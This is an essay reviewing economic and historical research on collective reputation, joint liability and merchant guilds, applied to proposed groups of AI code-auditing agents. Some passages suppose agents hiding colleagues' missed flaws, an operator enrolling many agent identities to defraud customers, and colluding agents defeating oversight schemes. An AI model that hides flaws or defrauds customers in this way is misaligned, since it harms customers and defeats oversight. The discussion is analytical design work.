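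The figure of 4/*n* is also an assumption about how customers react, and it leaves out the longer record that a large group gives customers to judge. *The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that a small firm that can't build a reputation alone has little reason to invest in quality, and that a shared brand can give it a reason. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) reports that in related work this benefit outweighs free riding as long as the group isn't too large. It also cites a claim that Washington State's apples got worse in the 1990s partly because so many growers shared the name.

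More than 16,000 growers and 300 houses share the Champagne name and ship over 300 million bottles a year (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024, *Collective Quality*). No single grower can do the name much harm, so fear of damaging it can't be what keeps growers careful. But the name has had legal protection since at least the Treaty of Versailles, and outsiders can't simply adopt it.

### Can a name be too good?

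When a seller has an excellent reputation, customers already expect good work, so another success hardly raises their opinion, and they may blame a single failure on bad luck. The seller can then save money by doing worse work for a while, which economists call milking a reputation.

Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019) show that sharing a brand can reduce this temptation. Their model has two firms that sell either under one brand or under separate ones. Only a competent firm can pay to improve its chance of making a good product. Customers remember how the last two products turned out, but under a shared brand they don't know which firm made which. Two good products in a row might both have come from the same firm, so customers never become as sure that either firm is competent as they could under separate brands. A competent firm in a shared brand therefore has more to gain from another success.

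The shared brand also has a drawback, because each firm can free ride on the other's efforts in later periods. Sharing generally gives the stronger incentive when firms care mostly about the near future, since milking the reputation is a short-run temptation and free riding does its harm over a longer period.

It also depends on the kind of work. In a draft from 2016, Neeman and colleagues distinguish two cases:

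- **Quality control.** Competent firms rarely fail, so a bad product suggests that its maker is incompetent. A firm with its own brand may give up after one failure, because customers have written it off. A shared brand helps here if customers start with a low opinion of the firms, since they will allow that the other firm may be competent.
- **Exclusive know-how.** Only a competent firm can make a good product, so one success proves a lot. A firm with its own brand can milk its name and quickly win it back. A shared brand helps if customers start with a high opinion, because the name is harder to rebuild.

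Code auditing involves both quality control and know-how. Missing an obvious flaw suggests poor quality control, while finding a flaw that nobody else could find shows know-how. An auditing group might therefore strengthen its members' incentives on one kind of contract and weaken them on another.

Fleckinger and colleagues also find a benefit in sharing a name, in this case because some members free ride. In their model, good work costs some producers more than others. Experts confirm some of the good products and never expose the bad ones. A confirmed product sells for 1. An unconfirmed product sells for the average quality of the group's unconfirmed products, where a good product counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Producers with high costs don't do good work, which lowers the price of unconfirmed products and gives producers with low costs a stronger reason to seek confirmation.

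When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and experts confirm two-thirds of good products, half of all products are good under a single shared name, compared with about 45% under individual names. The group also spends less on each good product, because the producers with the lowest costs make all of them.

But those producers would be better off leaving. A producer with no costs earns 0.75 in the group and 1 alone. When the best producer leaves, the next best has the same reason to go, and so on until everyone sells under their own name. This happens even when the producers would have earned more in total by staying.

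Payments between members can hold the group together. In what Fleckinger and colleagues call a bonus club, every producer pays 1 to join and receives a bonus for each confirmed product. When experts confirm two-thirds of good products, the bonus is 1.5. Good work is then worthwhile for everyone, and two-thirds of members collect the bonus, so the bonuses add up to exactly the fees. The club doesn't need to know anybody's costs. But members must pay the fee in advance, and they have a reason to pretend that experts confirmed their work. In another scheme, a shared retailer sells all the products and pays only for confirmed ones. This removes the fee but gives the retailer a reason to hide confirmations.

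It is uncertain how strongly this unravelling would affect AI agents. The model assumes that customers know the costs of a producer who sells alone, and so know how far to trust it. In an open population where any agent can get a new name for free, the best of the forty auditors might leave the group and find that customers trust it no more than any other stranger. The threat would be more serious if a marketplace kept reliable ratings of individual agents, because these could draw the strongest members out of the groups that most needed them.

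### Why the models disagree

A good shared reputation makes members more careful in Tirole's model but less careful in the main model of *Collective Quality*. Fleckinger and colleagues attribute the difference to one assumption about whether outsiders hear about good work or bad work.

Let *μ* be the price of unchecked work, which measures the group's reputation, and let *e* be the chance that news about a particular job gets out. If only good news gets out, good work has a chance *e* of selling for 1 instead of *μ*, an expected gain of *e*(1 − *μ*). If only bad news gets out, bad work has a chance *e* of selling for 0 instead of *μ*, so good work avoids an expected loss of *eμ*. If both kinds get out with chance *e*, the total advantage of good work is *e*(1 − *μ*) + *eμ* = *e*, which doesn't depend on the group's reputation. The table shows the highest cost at which good work is still worthwhile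 when *e* is 0.5.

| News that reaches outsiders | Highest worthwhile cost | With a poor name (*μ* = 0.2) | With a good name (*μ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good news | *e*(1 − *μ*) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Only bad news | *eμ* | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both equally | *e* | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Corruption fits the row for bad news, because nobody reports that an official refused a bribe. Wine is closer to the row for good news, since critics tend to write about the bottles they like. Members in both cases have less reason to do good work than they would if both good and bad news became public.

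Routine code audits look more like corruption, where bad news gets out, than wine, where good news does. A missed flaw may become public when somebody exploits it, but a correct report of "no problems found" attracts no attention. If so, an auditing group with a good reputation would find it fairly easy to stay honest, but one with a bad reputation could be stuck with it. Strict admission should also help. When only bad news gets out, a group that admits only producers with costs below *e* can reach a point where every member does good work. But when only good news gets out, removing the weaker members improves the group's reputation and so gives the rest less reason to try.

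A group could also change which results become public by rerunning a random sample of its members' audits and publishing every result, good or bad, under the member's own name. This would move the group towards the bottom row. Members would then work for the sake of their own results, and the shared name would still affect how much they earned but no longer how hard they tried.

### What happened after real scandals

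In 2008, Chinese dairy products turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined official inspection reports with export records for individual firms and products. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national industry trend. The effect on dairy firms without contaminated products was 64% as large, or a fall of roughly 54% if the two effects are on the same scale. The published version (Bai et al., 2022) also reports sizable spillovers.

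This was far more collective punishment than the worked example's 4/*n* implies for a whole national industry. Foreign buyers evidently didn't treat the contaminated firms as a few exceptions. One reason may be that many firms failed at once, which is better evidence of a common problem than a single breach.

Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. This is discouraging for any group that hopes to protect its innocent members by checking them after a scandal. Buyers may have doubted the inspectors, who came from the same country as the firms, or may never have heard the results. Chinese news reports usually listed the contaminated firms, while foreign reports usually didn't. Bai and colleagues found smaller spillovers in places where people had better information about who was involved, and found that new firms suffered more than established ones,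 much as newcomers do in Tirole's model.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which came to light in 2015, had a similar effect on its rivals. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019) estimates that the scandal cut the US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. The main cause was damage to the reputation of German carmakers in general, although some buyers were avoiding diesel cars of any make and others switched from Volkswagen to its German rivals.

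Both studies show that outsiders punish innocent firms for what others do. They don't show that the prospect of this punishment makes anyone more honest, and it didn't prevent either scandal. The Chinese dairy exporters and the German carmakers also weren't membership groups of the kind proposed for agents. BMW, for example, couldn't inspect Volkswagen's engines or expel Volkswagen from the group.

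## Do members who answer for one another police one another?

Under joint liability, members pay or lose access when another member fails. This is meant to give them a reason to use what they know about each other, which outsiders often can't easily find out. The best evidence comes from small loans to poor borrowers. In a randomised trial in the Philippines, jointly liable borrowers watched each other more closely than individually liable ones, but the two groups repaid about equally well.

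### What an outsider gains by punishing a group

Suppose a marketplace wants to catch careless code audits. Rerunning an audit costs it $40 in computing, and it doesn't know which ones to rerun. The other auditors may have a better idea, from clues such as a colleague finishing unusually fast. If these clues let them check only the most suspicious 5% of audits, the average cost of checking falls from $40 per audit to $2. Fining the whole group for each bad audit gives its members a reason to act on clues that the marketplace can't see.

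The legal scholar Daryl Levinson defends group punishment on similar grounds in "Collective Sanctions" (2003). The members needn't share the blame, he argues, as long as they are well placed to identify, watch and control whoever did wrong. Punishing a group therefore makes little sense if its members know no more than the outsider who punishes them, or can't influence each other's behavior.

Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s. Hal Varian, among others, studied when an employer or lender should make one contract with a group rather than one with each member. Much of the later work tried to explain microcredit, in which lenders such as Bangladesh's Grameen Bank made small loans to groups of people who had no collateral. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, summarise the main arguments. Joseph Stiglitz showed that joint liability can lead borrowers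 to choose safer investments, so the lender can charge less interest. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate considered borrowers who can repay but would rather not. A lender can do little to them, but their neighbours can shame or shun them.

Joint liability can also improve how groups choose their members. Suppose five auditors share the cost of their failures equally, and a careful auditor causes $100 of losses a year while a careless one causes $600. A careful auditor pays $100 a year with four careful partners and $500 with four careless ones. Every auditor wants careful partners, but only careful auditors can offer the same in return, so careful auditors tend to group together.

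Groups of agents can't rely on gossip or shame the way villages do. They would have to put pressure on the agents' operators, mainly through money and the threat of expulsion.

### What happened when a bank dropped joint liability

The Green Bank of Caraga, in the Philippines, lent to women with small businesses through centres that typically started with 15 to 30 borrowers. If a borrower couldn't pay, the others in her group of five had to cover the debt. The rest of the centre became liable only if the group didn't cover it. This gave a few people a strong reason to watch each borrower, which reduces the free riding that weakens monitoring in large groups.

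From August 2004, the bank removed joint liability from 80 randomly chosen centres out of 169 on the island of Leyte. It also moved the groups' shared savings into individual accounts, but members still met every week and repaid in front of each other. The existing borrowers had all joined under joint liability, so Giné and Karlan could separate its effect on behaviour from its effect on who joins.

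The trial found no increase in default over almost three years. On average, only 0.2% of the money due was still unpaid when a loan matured, and removing joint liability had an estimated effect close to zero on that figure. The result is less precise for the number of late payers. About 3.1% of loans had something unpaid 30 days after maturity, and the estimated effect was a rise of 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The trial therefore rules out large losses for the bank, but not a doubling in the share of late loans. Borrowers also took smaller loans after the change, which might have hidden a rise in default, but loans issued before the change that came due afterwards showed no rise either.

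In a working paper, Giné and Karlan (2009) found that members of centres without joint liability knew less about who had missed payments and were worse at predicting who would miss them next. They also forced out fewer of their peers, while the bank's loan officers forced out more. Members may have known less simply because they no longer had to help pay other people's missed instalments, but together the results suggest that joint liability made members police each other.

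The extra policing may have achieved little because public repayment and the hope of another loan were already enough to get most borrowers to repay. The policing seems to have mattered more for borrowers with weak social ties to others in their centre, who were more likely to default after the bank removed joint liability. Forty auditors run by strangers would probably resemble those borrowers more than the average one, so the overall result may understate what joint liability could do for agents.

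In a second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only, and eventually opened centres in 68 of them. Default rates again did not clearly differ after two years, but loan officers spent about 90 minutes more per week on repayment at each centre with individual liability. The average across all the centres was 108 minutes. The staff-time result comes from only 44 centres, but it fits the theory well, since the bank's staff did more of the work when members had less reason to supervise each other.

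### Why the Mongolian results look different

*Group Lending or Individual Lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages. XacBank offered group loans with joint liability in 15 villages, individual loans in another 15, and no loans to the participating women in the other 10. After about 18 months, women in the group-loan villages were about 10 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in the villages without loans. Their households also consumed about $19 more food a month than households in the villages without loans. Average food consumption before the trial was $108 a month. The individual loans had no clear effect on business ownership or food consumption. The published article, *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio and colleagues, 2015), reports the same contrast but finds no effect of the group loans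 on household income.

Both research teams found no difference in default between group and individual loans. Attanasio and colleagues' more favourable results for joint liability concern what women did with the money, which Giné and Karlan didn't measure in the same way.

The Mongolian trial also changed several things at once. Groups had to save 20% of the loan amount together before borrowing, while 91% of individual loans had collateral, worth close to 90% of the loan on average. Women in group-loan villages received more loans, an average of 0.99 each compared with 0.57 in individual-loan villages. Joint liability may have helped, but so may the savings rule or the extra credit.

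Attanasio and colleagues suggest that groups pressured their members to invest the money they borrowed, but the evidence is indirect. In villages where women had borrowed for at least six months, group borrowers were 8 percentage points less likely to give money or goods to friends, while individual borrowers became more likely to do so. Group borrowers may have given less because their groups were watching, or because they needed the cash for their new businesses.

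Two other studies found improvements when lenders switched the other way, from individual to joint liability. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, found that repayment improved at an Indian lender after it switched in 2007. But Giné and Karlan point out that the lender also changed its interest rate, instalments and method of payment. Mahmud (2015), in *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, also reports significant improvement after a lender in Pakistan switched. These results are a reason not to dismiss joint liability, though the Philippine trials isolate its effect better.

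None of this evidence tests the kind of policing that code audits would need. A lender knows on the due date whether a borrower has paid, so members can't hide a default, but auditors could hide a missed flaw. Neither the Philippine nor the Mongolian trial measured whether people report a colleague's hidden failure when the report will cost them money.

### How shared penalties can backfire

Shared penalties can tempt members to hide a flaw that a colleague missed. Let *r* be what each member loses if the group reports it, *h* what each loses if the group hides it and an outsider finds it, and *q* the chance of that happening. Reporting is cheaper only if

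*r < qh*

If a reported flaw costs each member $50 and a hidden one costs $200 when discovered, members lose less on average by reporting whenever the chance of discovery, *q*, is above 25%. But if they lose the same amount *P* either way, hiding the flaw saves each of them (1 − *q*)*P* on average, so a heavier penalty makes hiding more attractive. A marketplace that wants to hear about flaws has to charge much less for those the group reports itself.

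According to Giné and Karlan, Ashok Rai and Tomas Sjöström concluded that a loan contract can do better than either joint or individual liability alone if it gets borrowers to report truthfully on each other. It is unclear whether loan officers collect such reports in practice.

Members may also become careless because they expect others to rescue them. Attanasio and colleagues cite laboratory-style games by Greg Fischer in which players who knew little about each other's choices took more risks under joint liability. Requiring partners to approve each project in advance reduced the problem.

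Reliable members may leave or never join, because they pay for others more often than others pay for them. Centres where the Philippine bank removed joint liability had about three more active borrowers on average than they would otherwise have had; the overall average was 15. New borrowers in those centres also reported less trouble repaying than new borrowers elsewhere. Giné and Karlan's working paper suggests that joint liability had been keeping good borrowers away.

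One default can also set off others. Besley and Coate showed that borrowers who would repay their own loans may default if they must also cover too many of their partners' debts. Economists call this strategic default, because the borrowers have the money but choose not to pay.

Suppose five borrowers owe $100 each, and each values the chance to borrow again at $200. The lender will cut off the whole group unless those who repay their own loans also cover the full shortfall. The table compares this rule with a milder one that requires them to cover only half.

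| Members who default | Each of the others pays (full liability) | Each of the others pays (half liability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $125 | $113 |
| 2 | $167 | $133 |
| 3 | $250 | $175 |
| 4 | $500 | $300 |

Under full liability, a third default makes the other two members stop paying, because they would have to spend $250 to keep something worth $200. Under half liability, they keep paying. *Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2012) models the same trade-off and finds that partial liability is best, because greater liability leads members to help each other more until it becomes so heavy that they default on purpose.

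Researchers were able to study such a chain of defaults in Kolar, a town in southern India, where on 28 January 2009 a religious committee banned Muslims from repaying microfinance loans. *Strategic Default in joint liability groups* (Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce, 2011) used records from seven lenders to examine how Hindu borrowers, who were exempt from the ban, responded. Some Hindus had loans in several groups, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated different loans.

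After the ban, the default rate among Hindu borrowers rose 28.5 percentage points more in groups that were more than a quarter Muslim than in groups with the fewest Muslims. If Hindus had decided that default was now acceptable, they would have stopped paying in all their groups. In a separate survey, 89% of Hindus who had missed payments said they had the money but chose not to pay. Lenders' staff treated everyone in a defaulting group as a defaulter, so individuals gained nothing by paying.

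Agents could face a similar shock if an update to a shared model made ten of the forty auditors unreliable on the same day. If the resulting claims were certain to use up every member's bond, the bonds would no longer give the other thirty an incentive to work carefully. A cap on what each member can lose for other members' failures would preserve some of that incentive.

### Is it fair to members who did nothing wrong?

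When one auditor cheats, thirty-nine others may lose money for something they didn't do and perhaps couldn't have known about. The usual reply is that those members chose to join, knew the rules, and profited from the group's reputation.

That reply is reasonable if they could have found work without joining. According to Giné and Karlan's working paper, 47% of the villages in the first Philippine trial had at least one lender that offered individual liability. Borrowers in the other villages had less choice. When the bank announced that it was dropping joint liability, no group complained, and the researchers typically saw members clapping. These women had agreed to joint liability, but apparently only because the loan required it.

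Operators of AI agents would be in a similar position if the main marketplaces dealt only with groups. Their consent would mean more if they could also sell alone, perhaps with a larger bond, and if they knew in advance the most they could lose. The arrangement would be fairer still if members paid more when they had a real chance to catch the bad work. Even then, consent can't justify harm to people who never joined, such as customers who depend on a suspended group.

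### When one network cuts off another

Operators of online networks sometimes punish everyone on another network for what a few of its users do. Many email filters, for example, block all messages from a particular server or domain. The Fediverse, a collection of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, has a similar practice called defederation. Only a server's own administrator can discipline an abusive user, but administrators of other servers can block the whole server.

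Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 such blocks from 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers that had replied to someone on the blocking server before the block, and compared them with similar accounts that no block had affected. Posting by a typical account on a blocked server fell by about 21% immediately after the block, from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. Accounts on the blocking servers showed no clear drop. A group punishment can therefore reduce participation in the punished group, including among users who did nothing wrong, without clearly reducing it in the group that imposes the punishment.

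The users' posts didn't become less toxic, according to software that estimates how likely a post is to drive people out of a discussion. Colglazier and colleagues didn't measure whether administrators of blocked servers then disciplined their users. The unchanged toxicity is only weak evidence that they didn't, because the accounts in the study weren't necessarily the ones that had caused the trouble.

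An administrator might also have good reasons not to respond. A blocked server can still reach the rest of the Fediverse, so it may not lose much, and its users often receive no explanation. A marketplace that suspends a group of agents could do better by naming the breach and stating what the group must do to return.

### Making sure that somebody could have stopped it

All these penalties assume that members had the power to prevent the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows how to design a decision process so that a chosen number of agents always have this power. In the paper, an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would follow, whatever the others did. A process has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach.

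Suppose a dangerous program goes live only if two auditors approve it, one after the other. Either could have stopped it by refusing, so both are responsible and the process has 2-oversight. Now suppose one approval is enough, and the owner can go to the second auditor if the first refuses. If the first approves, nobody is responsible in this sense. The first couldn't have guaranteed safety by refusing, because the second might have approved it, and the second never had a chance to act.

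Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some way of dividing the decisions among agents achieves *k*-oversight, then some way of dividing them among only *k* agents does too. So if a group of forty wants three auditors to be responsible for every dangerous release, and the process allows 3-oversight, only three members need to take part.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. The algorithm numbers each decision point by its distance from unavoidable harm. A point where harm is already certain gets 0, a point where one bad decision could make it certain gets 1, and so on. Agent 1 then makes all the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 those at points numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. A decision can lower the number by at most one, so any path to harm must include decisions by all *k* agents. Each agent can prevent the harm by always choosing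 an option that doesn't lower the number.

With 2-oversight, a single rogue agent can't cause harm if the other responsible agent uses its power to stop it. More generally, stopping *k* colluding agents requires (*k* + 1)-oversight. The definition could also make shared penalties fairer, because a group could penalize only the two auditors who approved a program, not the thirty-eight who had no say.

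But *k*-oversight doesn't guarantee that any agent will use its power or know when to use it. An auditor that misses a flaw still counts as responsible, because it could have rejected the program. An auditor can also guarantee safety by rejecting everything. The theorem doesn't cover rewards or penalties. Two auditors that run on the same model may miss the same flaw, and if one operator controls both, the second approval may add no protection.

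## Did merchant guilds and trading communities make strangers trustworthy?

Medieval merchants regularly gave credit to foreigners whom no court at home could reach. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that merchants' own groups made this possible. Another economic historian, Sheilagh Ogilvie, argues that merchant guilds mainly won privileges for their members, while public courts did much of the enforcing.

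### Why one merchant's boycott was too weak

A merchant guild was an association of merchants, usually from one town or region. In 1994 Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model in which the guild makes the ruler of a foreign trading city keep a promise to protect visiting merchants. Without the guild, the ruler could save money by leaving them unprotected, or could take their goods. Visiting merchants did need protection. In Boston, England, around 1241, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of not repaying a loan, and a crowd of English merchants beat and robbed the Flemings.

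If a ruler cheats a merchant, the merchant can stay away, and the ruler loses some tolls. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why this threat weakens as trade grows. When trade reaches its most valuable level, losing one merchant barely changes the total value, but protecting that merchant still costs money.

As an invented example, suppose *x* merchants bring a city trade worth *x*(200 − *x*) marks a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 marks a year with 100 merchants. The city takes 10% of the trade's value as a toll and spends 8% on protection, so it keeps 2%. It values an income of one mark a year, starting next year, at 9 marks today.

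| Marks, in today's value | With 50 merchants | With 100 merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not protecting one merchant this year | 12 | 8 |
| Lost if that merchant never returns | 18 | 0.18 |
| Lost if no merchant ever returns | 1,350 | 1,800 |

The city does better by keeping its promise when it has 50 merchants, but with 100 it gains by cheating any one of them. Even if four of the victim's friends also stayed away, the city would lose only 4.5 marks. But if all 100 left, it would lose far more than the 800 marks it could save by protecting nobody for a year.

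A guild could organise such a boycott, but its members would have a reason to break it. Once most merchants have left, each one who still comes is valuable again, so the city can offer good terms and has a reason to honour them. In the example, it could safely win back 72 merchants, and with them 92% of its trade. The embargo would then cost it only about 141 marks, less than the 144 it would save by cheating 18 merchants at once.

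Greif concludes that guilds often needed the power to punish members who broke an embargo. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) disagree. In their version of the model, in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, a guild must be able to restrict its membership but doesn't need to force members to comply.

### How German merchants disciplined Bruges

In 1280, the German merchants in Bruges and most of the other foreign merchants there moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg because Bruges kept violating their rights. They returned two years later, after Bruges negotiated. Bruges then respected the other foreigners' rights but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif attributes this to the Germans' local organisation having authority only over merchants who were in Bruges at the time, so it couldn't stop others from coming during an embargo.

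The German towns gradually acquired that power. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. In 1307–09 the Germans embargoed Bruges on their own and succeeded. By the next embargo, in 1358, the towns had formed the Hanseatic League, which threatened to exclude any disobedient town or merchant forever. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering privileges to individual cities. Kampen accepted, but it wasn't a member of the league. Cologne was a member and refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

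Kampen and Cologne responded differently, as the model predicts, although the league's growing size may also have contributed. But the guild protects its members from their host, and the model doesn't explain why members would deal honestly with their own customers. A group of AI agents could similarly protect its members from a marketplace that withheld their pay. It could also threaten a boycott to raise prices.

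### When a town answered for its merchants' debts

Another medieval institution, which Greif calls the community responsibility system, did give merchants a reason to be honest with strangers. Under this system, a court could make a merchant pay a compatriot's debt. *History Lessons* (Greif 2006) describes the trade it supported as impersonal, meaning that a lender didn't need to know a borrower's past, expect to meet the borrower again, or be able to warn future lenders.

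Suppose a merchant from Lucca borrowed 100 marks in Genoa, promised 10 in interest, and never paid. The lender would complain to a Genoese court. If the court found the complaint valid, it would seize the goods of any Lucca merchants in Genoa and demand compensation from Lucca. If the complaint had cost 10 marks to bring and check, the compensation would be 120 marks. Lucca might spend 5 marks on its own inquiry, pay Genoa, and fine the debtor 125. The debtor would then be 15 marks worse off than if they had repaid the 110 marks they owed.

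| Party | What it knew | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The borrower's name and town, but nothing about past conduct | The loan |
| Borrower | That the court at home could impose a fine | More than the debt, and perhaps a place in the town |
| Lender's court | What the contract and witnesses showed | Future business with the borrower's town |
| Borrower's court | Who the borrower was, and the borrower's side of the story | The trade of all the town's merchants, and any goods already seized |

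Greif's *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* stresses that these courts were biased towards their own citizens. Lucca's court still punished the debtor, because all the other merchants would have lost their business in Genoa if it had sheltered him. The arrangement also dealt with merchants on their last journey, who had no future trade to protect, because their town expected to keep trading after they retired.

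Sometimes two courts disagreed in good faith. In 1238 a woman called Beatrice told a Florentine court that the heirs of a Pisan owed her money. Pisa denied the claim, and Florence authorised retaliation. Towns in such disputes usually stopped trading with each other for a limited time. Greif argues that these breaks were necessary even if nobody had cheated. A debtor's town would always refuse claims if refusing had no consequences. But lenders' courts would invent claims if towns paid every one.

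The system was widespread. By 1256, cities with 65% of England's urban population (counting only cities of at least 5,000 people) had charters that allowed them to seize goods in this way. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention it. These figures don't show how much cheating the system prevented, but courts certainly used it. In 1155, university students in Bologna asked for immunity from seizure over loans they had nothing to do with.

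Lenders also had to know where a borrower came from, when most people had no surname and there were no photographs. It helped that merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together, witnessed one another's contracts, and often shared a dialect. Boerner and Ritschl (2011), in *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching*, show in a model that otherwise anonymous traders can get credit if others can identify their citizenship.

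### Why the system declined

The system encouraged trade, but growing trade made membership harder to check. Towns grew too large for everyone to know one another, and outsiders learned enough about a town to pass as its citizens. Someone from the surrounding countryside could pose as a townsman, cheat a foreigner, and go home to a village where the town's court had no power.

In 1275 a court at the St Ives fair in England held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. They replied that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then appeared, said that he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for damages. The accusers claimed that the court had no power over them because they were from London, which was exempt.

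English merchants could avoid such arguments by registering a debt with the royal chancery, although this was expensive. Greif found one registration for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271, and suggests that the older system was failing.

Rich merchants also turned against the system. They could borrow on their own reputations, but a court abroad might seize their goods because of what a stranger from their town had done. Once such merchants controlled Florence, they negotiated treaties to end the system, and in 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities in several Italian regions agreed to abolish it. The best producers in the model of Fleckinger and colleagues have a similar reason to leave a shared name.

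England abolished collective liability for debt by statute in 1275. Eight years later, another statute acknowledged that lenders were becoming poor because the law gave them no quick way to recover their money. Collective liability persisted in practice, and in the 1360s, 35% of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters still reflected it.

### What changes when one operator can create a thousand identities

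Software could settle a dispute over membership like the one at St Ives. If a group of AI agents cryptographically signed its members' credentials and published a dated membership list, it would be hard for an outsider to pose as a member or for the group to disown a real one.

However, a valid signature doesn't show how many members belong to the same operator. A medieval merchant could hardly collect citizenships, because becoming a Venetian meant paying taxes for at least ten years, and becoming Genoese took three. If a group of agents admitted anyone for $20, one operator could enroll 1,000 agents for $20,000. If each agent then took $200 from a customer and disappeared, the operator would make $180,000. A group that had promised compensation would owe $200,000 and be unable to fine the agents that had disappeared.

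The group could require a $200 bond from each member, but customers would then rely more on the bonds than on the group's ability to discipline its members. To work as a medieval town did, the group would have to limit how many agents each operator can enrol, or hold each operator liable for all of its own agents. Both require the group to know who the operators are.

A membership group for AI agents would also need a way to hold operators accountable after they leave. When Italian debtors began to flee their home towns, Florence signed at least twelve treaties between 1254 and 1298 that let each city detain the other's runaway merchants. These treaties are a precedent for groups of agents that share lists of expelled operators.

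### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Greif's best-known historical case is the Maghribis, Jewish traders who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to representatives in distant ports, who could lie about the sale price. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) argues that representatives stayed honest mainly because one known to cheat would lose business with the whole community of traders, which he calls a coalition.

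Greif argues that merchants who had lost nothing to a cheat still had reason to boycott him, because a person whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again and is therefore riskier to employ. This holds as long as merchants expect one another to avoid the cheat too. If they expect others not to care, the boycott never starts. Greif thinks this was the situation in twelfth-century Genoa, where merchants relied more on courts and on the threat to dismiss their own representatives.

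Most of the evidence about the Maghribis comes from papers that a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept because they might contain the name of God. In one letter, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader accused of embezzlement, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another, he wrote that nobody would go into partnership with him.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) say in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, but argue that it had no clear membership and wasn't exclusive. They also say the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their representatives, much as European merchants did.

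Part of the dispute is over individual words. According to Greif's reply, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that Abūn's accuser went to a court of law. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, and that the letter is mostly about Abūn's reputation.

Greif also counted the cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. He found between six and ten Muslim representatives and partners, and at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the trade that merchants conducted abroad through representatives. He found at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over a representative's conduct.

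Edwards and Ogilvie object that the collection leaves out cases in Muslim courts, which kept their records in Arabic script, so nobody can tell how important the law was. Greif replies that many papers in Arabic script survive, and that legal records are the largest group of historical documents in the collection.

These counts make it unlikely that the traders routinely sued one another. But few lawsuits could mean that the threat of a lawsuit was enough, as Greif acknowledges. He therefore adds that the Jewish courts were weak, because they had few penalties and struggled to trace people who moved away. In one case, a merchant waited about ten years before taking legal action against a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money.

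The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that the traders used reputation as well as courts, and Greif denies claiming that the coalition was exclusive. Neither side describes a body that admitted or expelled traders, or that made honest traders liable for another's cheating. The Maghribis are therefore better evidence for sharing information about individuals than for shared liability.

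Kadens (2023) raises a more basic doubt, about whether concern for reputation makes members of a community honest. Kadens says the presumption that merchants were honest helped sustain the myth of the law merchant, a body of commercial law that medieval traders supposedly made and enforced themselves.

### Did guilds serve trade or themselves?

Ogilvie argues more broadly against merchant guilds in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), saying that they mainly sought exclusive rights to particular goods and routes, which kept out competitors and raised prices. Merchants could enforce contracts in courts run by princes, towns and the Church, and many did. In separate work, Edwards and Ogilvie credit the success of the Champagne fairs, the major French trading fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, largely to the counts of Champagne, who protected visitors and provided courts.

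Greif asks why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants organise if guilds were only cartels. Ogilvie answers that rulers took a share of the profits, since guilds paid them for privileges, lent them money and helped them collect taxes.

Greif also points out that trade grew after merchants obtained guarantees of security. For example, Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before the city signed a treaty with the local ruler in 1161, and then rose to 1,057 lire. The treaty cut customs duties only slightly, so security probably mattered. But the ruler was Genoa's political ally, which may explain why he kept his word, and we can learn little from the case about what guilds added.

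The Champagne fairs combined public courts with collective liability. From 1260, the fairs' authorities could exclude a defaulter and then, if the courts at home did nothing, the defaulter's compatriots. The French king later put royal officials in charge, but in 1326 he concluded that this had reduced trade, and he restored collective liability. The threat against compatriots thus seems to have helped even where a public authority was available to enforce it.

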